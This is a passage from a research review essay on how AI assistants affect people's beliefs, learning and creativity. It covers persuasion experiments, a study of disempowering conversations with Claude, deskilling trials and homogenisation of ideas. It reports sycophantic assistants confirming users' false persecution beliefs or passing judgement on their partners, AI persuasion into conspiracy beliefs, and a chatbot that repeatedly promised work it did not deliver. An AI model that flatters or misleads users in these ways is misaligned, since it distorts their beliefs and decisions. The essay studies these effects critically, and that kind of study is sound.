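The same ability can correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting evidence. In 2026, however, a team also led by Costello reported that LLMs can talk people into believing conspiracy theories. The technique is the same in both cases, and whoever instructs the model decides whether it weakens or strengthens the belief. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention research in which conversations with AI raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the web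 did.

It is easier to change what people say than what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, an AI's effects on attitudes didn't predict its effects on behaviour, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

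People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, but it didn't raise three times as much money in total, because the control group also donated. The exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but it is much more certain that the AI was more effective than they were.

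However, the canvassers were writing by text, and canvassing usually happens in person. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before their turn. They might do better in person, or with people who already know and trust them. And people who readily give away a few pence they have just received may be more careful about a monthly payment or a vote.

### How much of the change lasts

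About a third of the effect on support for candidates remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their persuasion experiments for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people replied. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

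Ten months after a single conversation, only a small effect of 1.9 points remained. Even that suggests the conversation changed some people's views, since people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have little reason to keep giving the same answer so much later. But the figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers registered the original experiments in advance but not the follow-up.

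### Would anyone listen outside an experiment?

The best reason to doubt that these results would carry over to real campaigns is probably that the participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation they didn't ask for, whereas a voter can close the window. Participants in the 2025 experiments could also leave after two turns without losing their basic fee, yet they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. They seem to have found the conversations interesting, but they had already set the time aside, and little else was competing for it.

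Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to spend 15 minutes with its AI, and the AI moves each of them by 12.9 points. The electorate's average opinion then shifts by about 0.26 points. If only 1.9 points per person remain by election day, the shift is 0.04 points. To have a large effect, the campaign would need to reach many more people or talk to them repeatedly close to the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly write that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. A general-purpose assistant can reach people more easily than any campaign because they open it of their own accord.

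Rivals will use AI as well. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump systems each moved people toward their own candidate, so two campaigns with equally good systems might largely cancel each other out. Courtrooms and elections have always depended on a similar balance between opposing sides. Nobody tested that balance here, however, because each participant heard only one side of an issue. It could fail if one side had much more money or better access to people. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a company supplying AI to both sides could tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with rivals that can afford large teams of fundraisers.

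### When people ask to be guided

In all these experiments, someone other than the participant chose where the conversation should lead. People more often go to an assistant with their own question, and some want an answer they can simply follow. The assistant could then influence them a great deal even if nobody set out to persuade them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers count someone as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Anthropic model screened the conversations, and another rated the remaining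 ones from "none" to "severe".

| Kind of disempowerment potential | What could happen | Most common form in the conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The assistant agrees with what the user already suspects |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the assistant decide what is right or good | The assistant passes verdicts on people's character |
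| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or actions | The assistant writes complete messages or scripts to use |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

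Users in these conversations often asked the assistant for confirmation, got it and built on it. The assistant rarely invented things. In some of the worst cases, people cited ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as evidence that someone was persecuting them, and the assistant agreed. In others, people asked whether a partner was manipulative, got a firm yes, and appeared to end the relationship partly on that basis.

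Some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had acted in ways they regretted, and in 0.048%, they found signs that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs. The true figures could be higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant.

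In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, for all three kinds. Approval fell well below average when people showed signs of regretting what they had done. But it stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings can therefore help a company find harm that users notice, but not harm that they don't recognize and may even approve of. The same weakness contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

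Anthropic's training doesn't necessarily reward disempowering answers, though. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the company's preference models, which help train assistants by predicting the answers people would favour. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, the model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated chats from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe potential had become more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise continued for months, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects can't be either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. Or, as models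 made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, so that troubled conversations became a larger share of the rated chats.

### How much weight the Claude study can bear

These figures are an AI model's judgments, based on single conversations, of what could have happened to users. They don't show what did happen. Anthropic made both the assistant and the models that rated it, and two of the study's four researchers worked there. The company had data that nobody outside could obtain, and it published results that were unfavorable to its product. Still, an outside team might have made different choices, and it can't easily repeat the analysis without the conversations. Users of other assistants may also behave differently.

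The model's ratings were within one level of human judgements in more than 95% of cases, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Errors also matter more when the events are rare. If the model wrongly rated just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. It could also have missed real cases. The broad differences between subjects are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

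The study also doesn't compare these conversations with what people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks an assistant whether they were wrong to shout at their brother might otherwise have asked a friend, who would probably have taken their side. The ratings count a direct moral verdict as a warning sign, on the view that an assistant should help people clarify their own values instead. That view is defensible, but people who ask a plain question sometimes want a plain answer, and may be better off with one. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that go against a person's values.

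### When a system settles what someone believes

Sharma and colleagues study single conversations, while Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, ask what happens when a conversation's conclusions stay with a person afterwards. They describe belief offloading as a kind of cognitive offloading in which people hand over to an AI the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens.

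In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant how to raise a problem with their partner. If the assistant only helps with the wording, it has just done some mental work for them. But if it also remarks that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, the user comes to believe that their partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument because of that belief, and sees the relationship that way for months.

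This meets all three of Guingrich and colleagues' conditions. The user holds the belief because of what the AI wrote, they reason or act on it, and it persists in other situations. The conditions are a matter of degree, and people can meet them without noticing. Similarly, biased autocomplete changed writers' opinions while seeming reasonable to them. The belief may also affect the user's other beliefs, for example if they start to reinterpret old disagreements with their partner.

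Someone unsure about a rent cap can ask an AI for the best arguments on each side, think about them and make up their own mind. Guingrich and colleagues call this delegation, because the person hands over the research but keeps the decision. It becomes offloading if they favour the cap mainly because the assistant's answer favoured it.

People already hold most of their beliefs about medicine or distant countries on trust, and they would be foolish to try to work everything out themselves. Guingrich and colleagues argue that AI is different because a human witness passes on a belief that somebody holds, while an AI generates or frames a claim that the user wouldn't have reached alone. This distinction is not very convincing, because a doctor who interprets a scan also gives the patient a conclusion they couldn't have reached alone.

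The differences in qualifications, oversight and scope matter more. A doctor has passed exams, answers to a regulator and mostly sticks to medicine. Sharma and colleagues use doctors as an example of people with great power over what others believe, which is why medical ethics emphasises the patient's own choices. An assistant gives advice on a rash, a mortgage and a marriage in the same confident tone, and being right about the first two is little evidence that it is right about the third. Trusting it can still be sensible where it has a good record and the user can check some of its answers.

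In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect had gone after ten months. This is some indirect evidence that a single conversation probably doesn't often produce a lasting belief. But the remaining average shift of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds for good. The participants also had no particular reason to return to the subject, unlike someone who consults an assistant about their marriage every evening. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain such effects or add to them.

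Even if each person's trust in AI is reasonable, many people now trust the same few systems. A thousand doctors give their patients somewhat different opinions, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most people who use LLMs rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction at once.

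## What happens to people's own problem-solving when they hand the work to AI?

People usually do better work while an AI is helping them. But when it supplies the answers, they often learn less than people who do the same task alone, and they tend to accept its mistakes. The extent of the harm depends on how the tool is designed and what people ask it for. Tutoring programs that hold back the answer can avoid most of the harm, and some AI teaching tools have improved learning.

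### From lists of links to single answers

An AI summary in Google's search results can answer a question before the user opens a page. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced a summary.

| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
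| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew's figures don't prove that Google's summaries take clicks away from websites, which Google has long denied. Thubron treats them as proof in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, but summaries appeared more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", and for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may need a single sentence, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website. They would click at different rates even without summaries.

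The summaries probably reduce clicks to websites somewhat, since they are meant to answer the question on the search page itself. If they caused the whole difference, they would have reduced clicks from all Google searches by only about 7%, because most searches had no summary. The loss would be larger if summaries have become more common since then.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an LLM's single fluent answer lets users skip judging the evidence themselves. But users may not have judged much evidence with ordinary search results either. In about two-thirds of the Google searches Pew studied, people went elsewhere on Google or left without clicking on any result, whether or not there was an AI summary.

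Assistants are also replacing forums. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior software developers described AI as their first stop for technical questions, ahead of Google, official documentation and Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. One called it "a tutor that's there for you". In 12 of 13 accounts, they had also stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which software library to use. They still asked about business rules and design decisions, and those questions are probably a better use of a senior colleague's time. But most thought they were learning less deeply than they would through reading and trial and error.

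### If fewer people ask in public

A public answer can help thousands of people with the same problem. Suppose an update to a software library stops an old command from working. On a forum, one person asks about it, another works out the fix, and everyone who later searches for the error message can find the answer. If the first hundred people ask an AI assistant instead, some will get a working fix, but each fix stays in a private conversation.

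This could also affect later AI models, which get much of their information from public text. A model might be trained on years of forum posts about the library's old version but on little about the new one. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit, which all depend on user contributions, together made up 15% of the sources in the summaries Pew examined. If summaries keep readers away from such sites, fewer readers may become contributors, and future summaries would have less to draw on.

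However, assistants may mainly take over repetitive questions, which would leave experts more time for difficult ones. A model can read a software library's new documentation, or write code and run it to see whether it works. AI companies may also be able to learn from private conversations, although the public and rival companies couldn't. The loss would probably be worst for knowledge that nobody has documented and no machine can test, such as which council department answers its phone.

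### Better results, lost skill and unchecked answers

People have always offloaded some mental work, for example by writing shopping lists. According to Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?*, psychologists coined the term "Google effect" in 2011 for people's tendency not to remember facts they could easily look up. With AI assistants, people can also offload the work of reaching an answer.

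Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant for a spreadsheet formula and finishes the spreadsheet sooner. A month later the assistant is unavailable, and she can't write a similar formula. She might have learned how if she had worked out the first one herself. The original formula may also have left out the last row of figures without her noticing.

One of these three effects can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. An experiment that measures only the quality of the spreadsheet can't show whether she has learned anything or would catch a mistake. She could also check every formula carefully and still forget how to write one.

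### A maths tutor that gives answers and one that gives hints

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tools with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum.

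Some pupils practised without AI. Others used a GPT-4 tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group used a version that the researchers had instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

| Tool used in practice | Practice results, compared with pupils without AI | Test results, compared with pupils without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to ordinary ChatGPT | +48% | −17% |
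| Tutor that gave hints | +127% | About the same |

These are relative changes, so if pupils who practised without AI averaged 60 marks on the test, those who had used the ChatGPT-style tool would average about 50.

The hint-giving tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, yet they did no better on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, and a teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both tools were a success. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

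Bastani and colleagues think pupils relied too much on the ChatGPT-style tool and missed the practice they needed. Because this was a large randomised experiment in ordinary classes, it is some of the best evidence that AI can harm learning. But it covered one school and four sessions. Over a year, pupils might learn to use the tool more sensibly, or they might fall further behind.

### Learning to program with an assistant

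Adults often have to learn a new skill to finish their work, and they may care more about finishing than learning. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

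The group without AI averaged 67% on the quiz and the AI group averaged 50%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the AI group would score below about 77% of the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice.

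The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But the assistant helped people finish. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

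| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left all the code to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
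| Got code from AI, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. Those who got code from it could still learn if they also tried to understand the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have learned more anyway. The groups are also so small that one person could change an average considerably.

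The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, which gave people a reason to let the AI do the work. Employees on a deadline have a similar incentive, but a student with plenty of time may not. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

Programmers may learn even less when they use newer coding agents, which can carry out longer tasks with less involvement from them. Shen and Tamkin expect this because people think about a task while they compose questions, and agents require fewer questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

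The programmers in this experiment learned less of a new skill, rather than losing one they already had. Shen and Tamkin also cite research in which AI improved people's writing or data analysis, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without AI. Those people gained no lasting skill from the AI, but that doesn't mean they became worse than before.

### When the assistant is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice an assistant's mistakes, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 pence, but it costs 10 pence.

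In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each question, the researchers secretly randomized whether the assistant gave the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

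People consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from strategic offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem. They count following a wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. People working alone also got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who agreed with the assistant would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

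Relying on the assistant helped people on average. It was right about half the time, and those who could consult it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people behaved the same way whatever the assistant's accuracy, they would do as well as those working alone with an assistant that was right only about 36% of the time. Ordinary assistants do much better than that on short puzzles. Trusting them is therefore often sensible, but when they mislead people, it can mean getting a question wrong that they would have got right alone.

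Deadlines increase both the benefit and the risk of using AI. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the accuracy of people working without AI from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the assistant at least twice answered 71% of questions correctly when the assistant was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that people can become more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all its answers. But they still accepted most of the wrong ones. People seldom get such quick feedback in everyday life. For example, someone who follows poor pension advice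 may not find out for twenty years.

### Is AI already eroding people's skills?

The popular claim that AI rots the brain goes well beyond the evidence. In 2025, MIT Media Lab researchers shared a preliminary study of the mental costs of writing essays with a chatbot, which made headlines and seemed to confirm the claim. But Refractor reports that the study was small and hadn't been peer reviewed, and that the researchers themselves warned that its conclusions applied only to essay writing.

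Surveys can't settle whether AI use weakens people's thinking either. Refractor describes a survey of more than 600 people in which the heaviest AI users reported the most cognitive offloading and scored lowest on critical thinking. This could mean that AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Shen and Tamkin mention a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers and other professionals reported putting in less mental effort when they used AI. Many tools exist to save effort, so this alone doesn't show that their thinking got worse.

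AI may also affect people differently depending on their ability. In another study that Refractor describes, 150 business students worked on one case without AI, then on a second case for which half of them could use ChatGPT. Students who had done poorly on the first case benefited from ChatGPT, while those who had done well did worse with it. Some of this could happen without AI, because an unusually good or bad result is often followed by a more ordinary one.

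*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the overall effect is hard to measure. Usage records can cover vast numbers of people, but they don't show what those people can do without AI. Controlled experiments can measure unaided ability, but only in much smaller groups. The paper notes that experiments repeatedly find that people perform better while using AI, but that their ability afterwards is unchanged or reduced, depending on the design. It doesn't claim this proves that AI is eroding learning at scale.

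The experiments described here also used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so not checking them does less harm, but they can also do more of the work, which leaves people with less practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a research review, found no statistically significant difference in learning effects between two generations of ChatGPT, or between shorter and longer periods of use. Both generations date from 2023 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about today's models.

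### Tools that help people learn

AI can help people learn when they would otherwise be stuck. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared maths help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help. People who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, while those without help improved by about 2%. People improved more with ChatGPT's help than with the human tutors', but that difference could have been due to chance.

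AI can also choose exercises for pupils instead of solving them. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports a randomised trial of an AI tutor that tailored problems to each pupil. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 56% of it. The researchers also equated the gain with six to nine months of extra schooling. That sounds much more impressive, but both descriptions can be accurate because pupils' scores on many tests rise slowly from year to year.

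A specialised system may not be necessary, since some of the benefit may come from simply telling an ordinary model to teach. One study tested a specialised system, *AI Cosmos* (2026). Immediately after using it, people had gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those who used a plain assistant. But its advantage over an LLM acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Several other designs make learners do more of the thinking. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI is not allowed to give answers and asks students to reflect on their strategy. The paper concludes that this can help students manage their own learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand less work to an assistant when they get feedback about their own thinking.

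A pupil whose AI tutor withholds answers can open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab. Even among paid volunteers in Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. When the researchers made the rule more explicit, about 25% still did. Schools may therefore need some supervised work without AI, whatever tutor they choose.

### What daily users think they gain

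Most of these experiments gave everyone the same task, so they can't show what people might attempt only because they have AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews, mostly in their homes and offices. These users most often described feeling more able to shape their own lives.

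A parent in Singapore knew nothing about support for his autistic son and didn't know what to ask. After using AI, he felt able to judge clinicians' expertise. A German flight attendant used it to start making music. An American photographed a broken door, and the assistant identified a part he couldn't name. Without AI, these people might have gone without help rather than become experts in autism services, music production or door fittings.

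Mistakes rarely put these users off. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. An American medical student got a false figure when he asked for investment advice, but said he had never expected the chatbot to be reliable. He still didn't notice the error until late in a long conversation, so knowing that an assistant makes mistakes doesn't ensure that someone will spot a particular one.

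Many users also worried about losing abilities. One American who had to stop himself from asking AI to do a simple sum thought, "You're getting dumb." People with little confidence in their own judgement could have a harder time. One woman kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its version must be better than hers, then blamed herself for wasting time. People with unstable lives or little support tended to report the largest gains, but they also relied on AI for more sensitive matters.

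The study measures how capable people feel, which can differ from how capable they are. Bastani's pupils were too optimistic about their learning, and Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident even when half of the AI's answers were wrong. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. The study also included only daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried AI and given it up.

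*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports similar evidence from work. In its survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, 45% described doing familiar work faster with AI and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools. Still, someone who builds a useful program they couldn't have built alone has gained something, even if they couldn't build it again without help.

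### When losing a skill matters

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, and it rarely matters because calculators are cheap, widely available and almost never wrong. But losing a skill can be trivial for one person and serious for another. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may get lost when the signal fails, which is usually a small inconvenience, but getting lost could be a disaster for a mountain rescuer.

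A calculator leaves the person to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI assistant can choose the method, carry it out and justify the answer. Someone who has never practised may be unable to tell whether the method suits the problem, and the explanation may sound just as convincing when it doesn't.

People's ability to check an AI's work matters more when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes do serious harm. Suppose an AI makes 500 changes to a company's software each year and 2% contain a serious error. A skilled reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 2 through, while an unskilled one who catches 30% lets 7 through. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, it would make one serious error every two years on average, and the reviewer's skill would matter much less, though it would still matter a great deal if a single error could kill someone.

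Experts can lose skills too. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. The research found that doctors who repeatedly deferred to the software's recommendations could become worse at diagnosis without it. Patients might still be better off if the doctor and the software together catch more disease than the doctor used to catch alone. But the hospital would then depend on the software and would need some doctors who could work without it or recognise when it was failing.

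Training new workers may be harder than preserving the skills of experienced ones. Many of the people who now check AI-written code learned by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. If juniors hand that work to AI, their employer may get as much done this year but have fewer people able to check the AI's code in ten years. The employer pays for the extra practice, but the junior may later take the skill to another company, so employers may provide less practice than everyone would want.

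People need different skills. Someone who needs one spreadsheet formula a year can reasonably let an AI assistant write it, but a bookkeeper who signs off a company's accounts should be able to tell when a formula has missed a row.

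## Are people's ideas and solutions becoming more alike?

In experiments, people who get ideas from the same AI tend to produce work that is more alike, even when each person's work improves. The effect can be small, and it seems to depend on everyone getting similar suggestions. Outside experiments, it is less clear whether ideas are converging. Studies of scientific papers reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

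### How researchers measure variety

Researchers can't detect homogenisation from a single text, so they compare many. They usually use software to turn each text into a long list of numbers, much as X does with posts, and then calculate how closely the lists match. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. This method can compare thousands of texts, but a shared subject, format or tone raises the score as well as shared ideas.

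Counting ideas is more direct. Suppose 100 people suggest a name for a café. Ninety offer a pun on "bean" and the other ten each have an idea of their own. That makes 11 ideas, but the group is hardly varied. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the effective number of ideas, where p is the share of suggestions that use each idea:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

It is 1.7 for the café, so the group has less variety than one split evenly between two ideas. This method's weakness is that a person or an LLM has to decide which suggestions count as the same idea.

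### Why a few models could narrow many people's ideas

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that LLMs are standardising how people write and reason. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it in March 2026. *AI may be making us think and write more alike* (Grimmett) describes it as an opinion paper. The paper draws on other people's studies instead of reporting a new experiment.

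LLMs learn to predict likely text, so they produce common phrases and ideas more often than rare ones. Many people use the same few models. Users also often accept a suggestion because it seems good enough, when they might have come up with something different.

Suppose 40% of best men would open a wedding speech with a joke about the groom being late. An assistant suggests that joke 90% of the time. Half of all best men accept its suggestion, and the other half keep their own opening. The share of speeches with the joke rises to 65% (half of 90% plus half of 40%), even though nobody has copied anyone else and each speech may be better than the one its writer had planned.

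People who never use an assistant could also be affected. Sourati told Grimmett that he would feel pressure to conform if many people around him spoke and thought in a certain way. Sourati and colleagues add that users could come to see the step-by-step reasoning that models display as the only proper way to think. This claim is more speculative than their claims about style and ideas, which have some experimental support.

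### When a group needs variety

Suppose 50 people work on a problem separately, and each has an independent 5% chance of solving it. The chance that they all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. Now suppose they all follow one AI model that gives everyone the same answer and is right 20% of the time. Each person is four times as likely to have the right answer, but the group's chance of finding it falls to 20%.

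| How the 50 people work | Average number who solve it | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All separately | 2.5 | 92% |
| 25 separately, 25 with the model | 6.25 | 78% |
| All with the model | 10 | 20% |

Real cases lie between these extremes. People who work separately have often read the same books and make some of the same mistakes. People who use the same model ask it different questions and sometimes reject its answers. The middle row shows that a group can get much of the benefit of a model without losing most of its variety, if enough people still work independently.

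Which column matters depends on the problem. A group looking for a new battery material needs only one success, as long as the rest of the group recognises it. If 50 people are filling in their tax returns, each needs the right answer, so the model is clearly better.

Shared mistakes can also affect the people being judged. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model and so make correlated errors. A job applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually try another. But if ten employers screen applications with the same model, all ten may reject her for the same bad reason.

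### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on AI and variety, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

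Stories by people with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they seemed, than stories written without AI. Almost all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, while the most creative writers did well with or without AI.

The stories within each AI group were also more alike than the unaided stories. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. These increases are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures usually quoted, 10.7% and 8.9%, are the increases as shares of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories, not percentage increases in similarity.

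Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. The comparison fits if readers want many different stories, but a reader who sees only one gets a slightly better story and loses nothing.

Other experiments have found the same pattern in different kinds of work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one in which ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike because the model gave them similar suggestions. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) cite a study in which AI made management consultants' solutions to clients' problems better but less varied. They also cite one in which advertisements became 60% more similar when AI wrote them and 32% more similar when it only reviewed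 people's drafts.

Wan and Kalman suspected that the problem lay in how Doshi and Hauser had used the model, since everyone's story ideas came from the same kind of prompt. They had an AI invent ten characters with different backgrounds and ways of thinking, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and write 30 plots as each of them. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83 out of 100. Plots from the original prompt averaged 91. (The varied plots also came from a newer model, which may explain some of the gap.)

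When people then wrote stories using the varied plots, their stories were about as diverse as those of people who wrote unaided. This second experiment was small and could have missed a modest loss of variety. Still, it makes sense that people converge less when their suggestions differ, and it means that getting ideas from AI doesn't have to make people's work more alike.

### Convergence towards one culture

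Groups can become more alike because one moves towards the other. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western writing styles. They also saved Americans more effort than Indians, presumably because Americans had less to correct.

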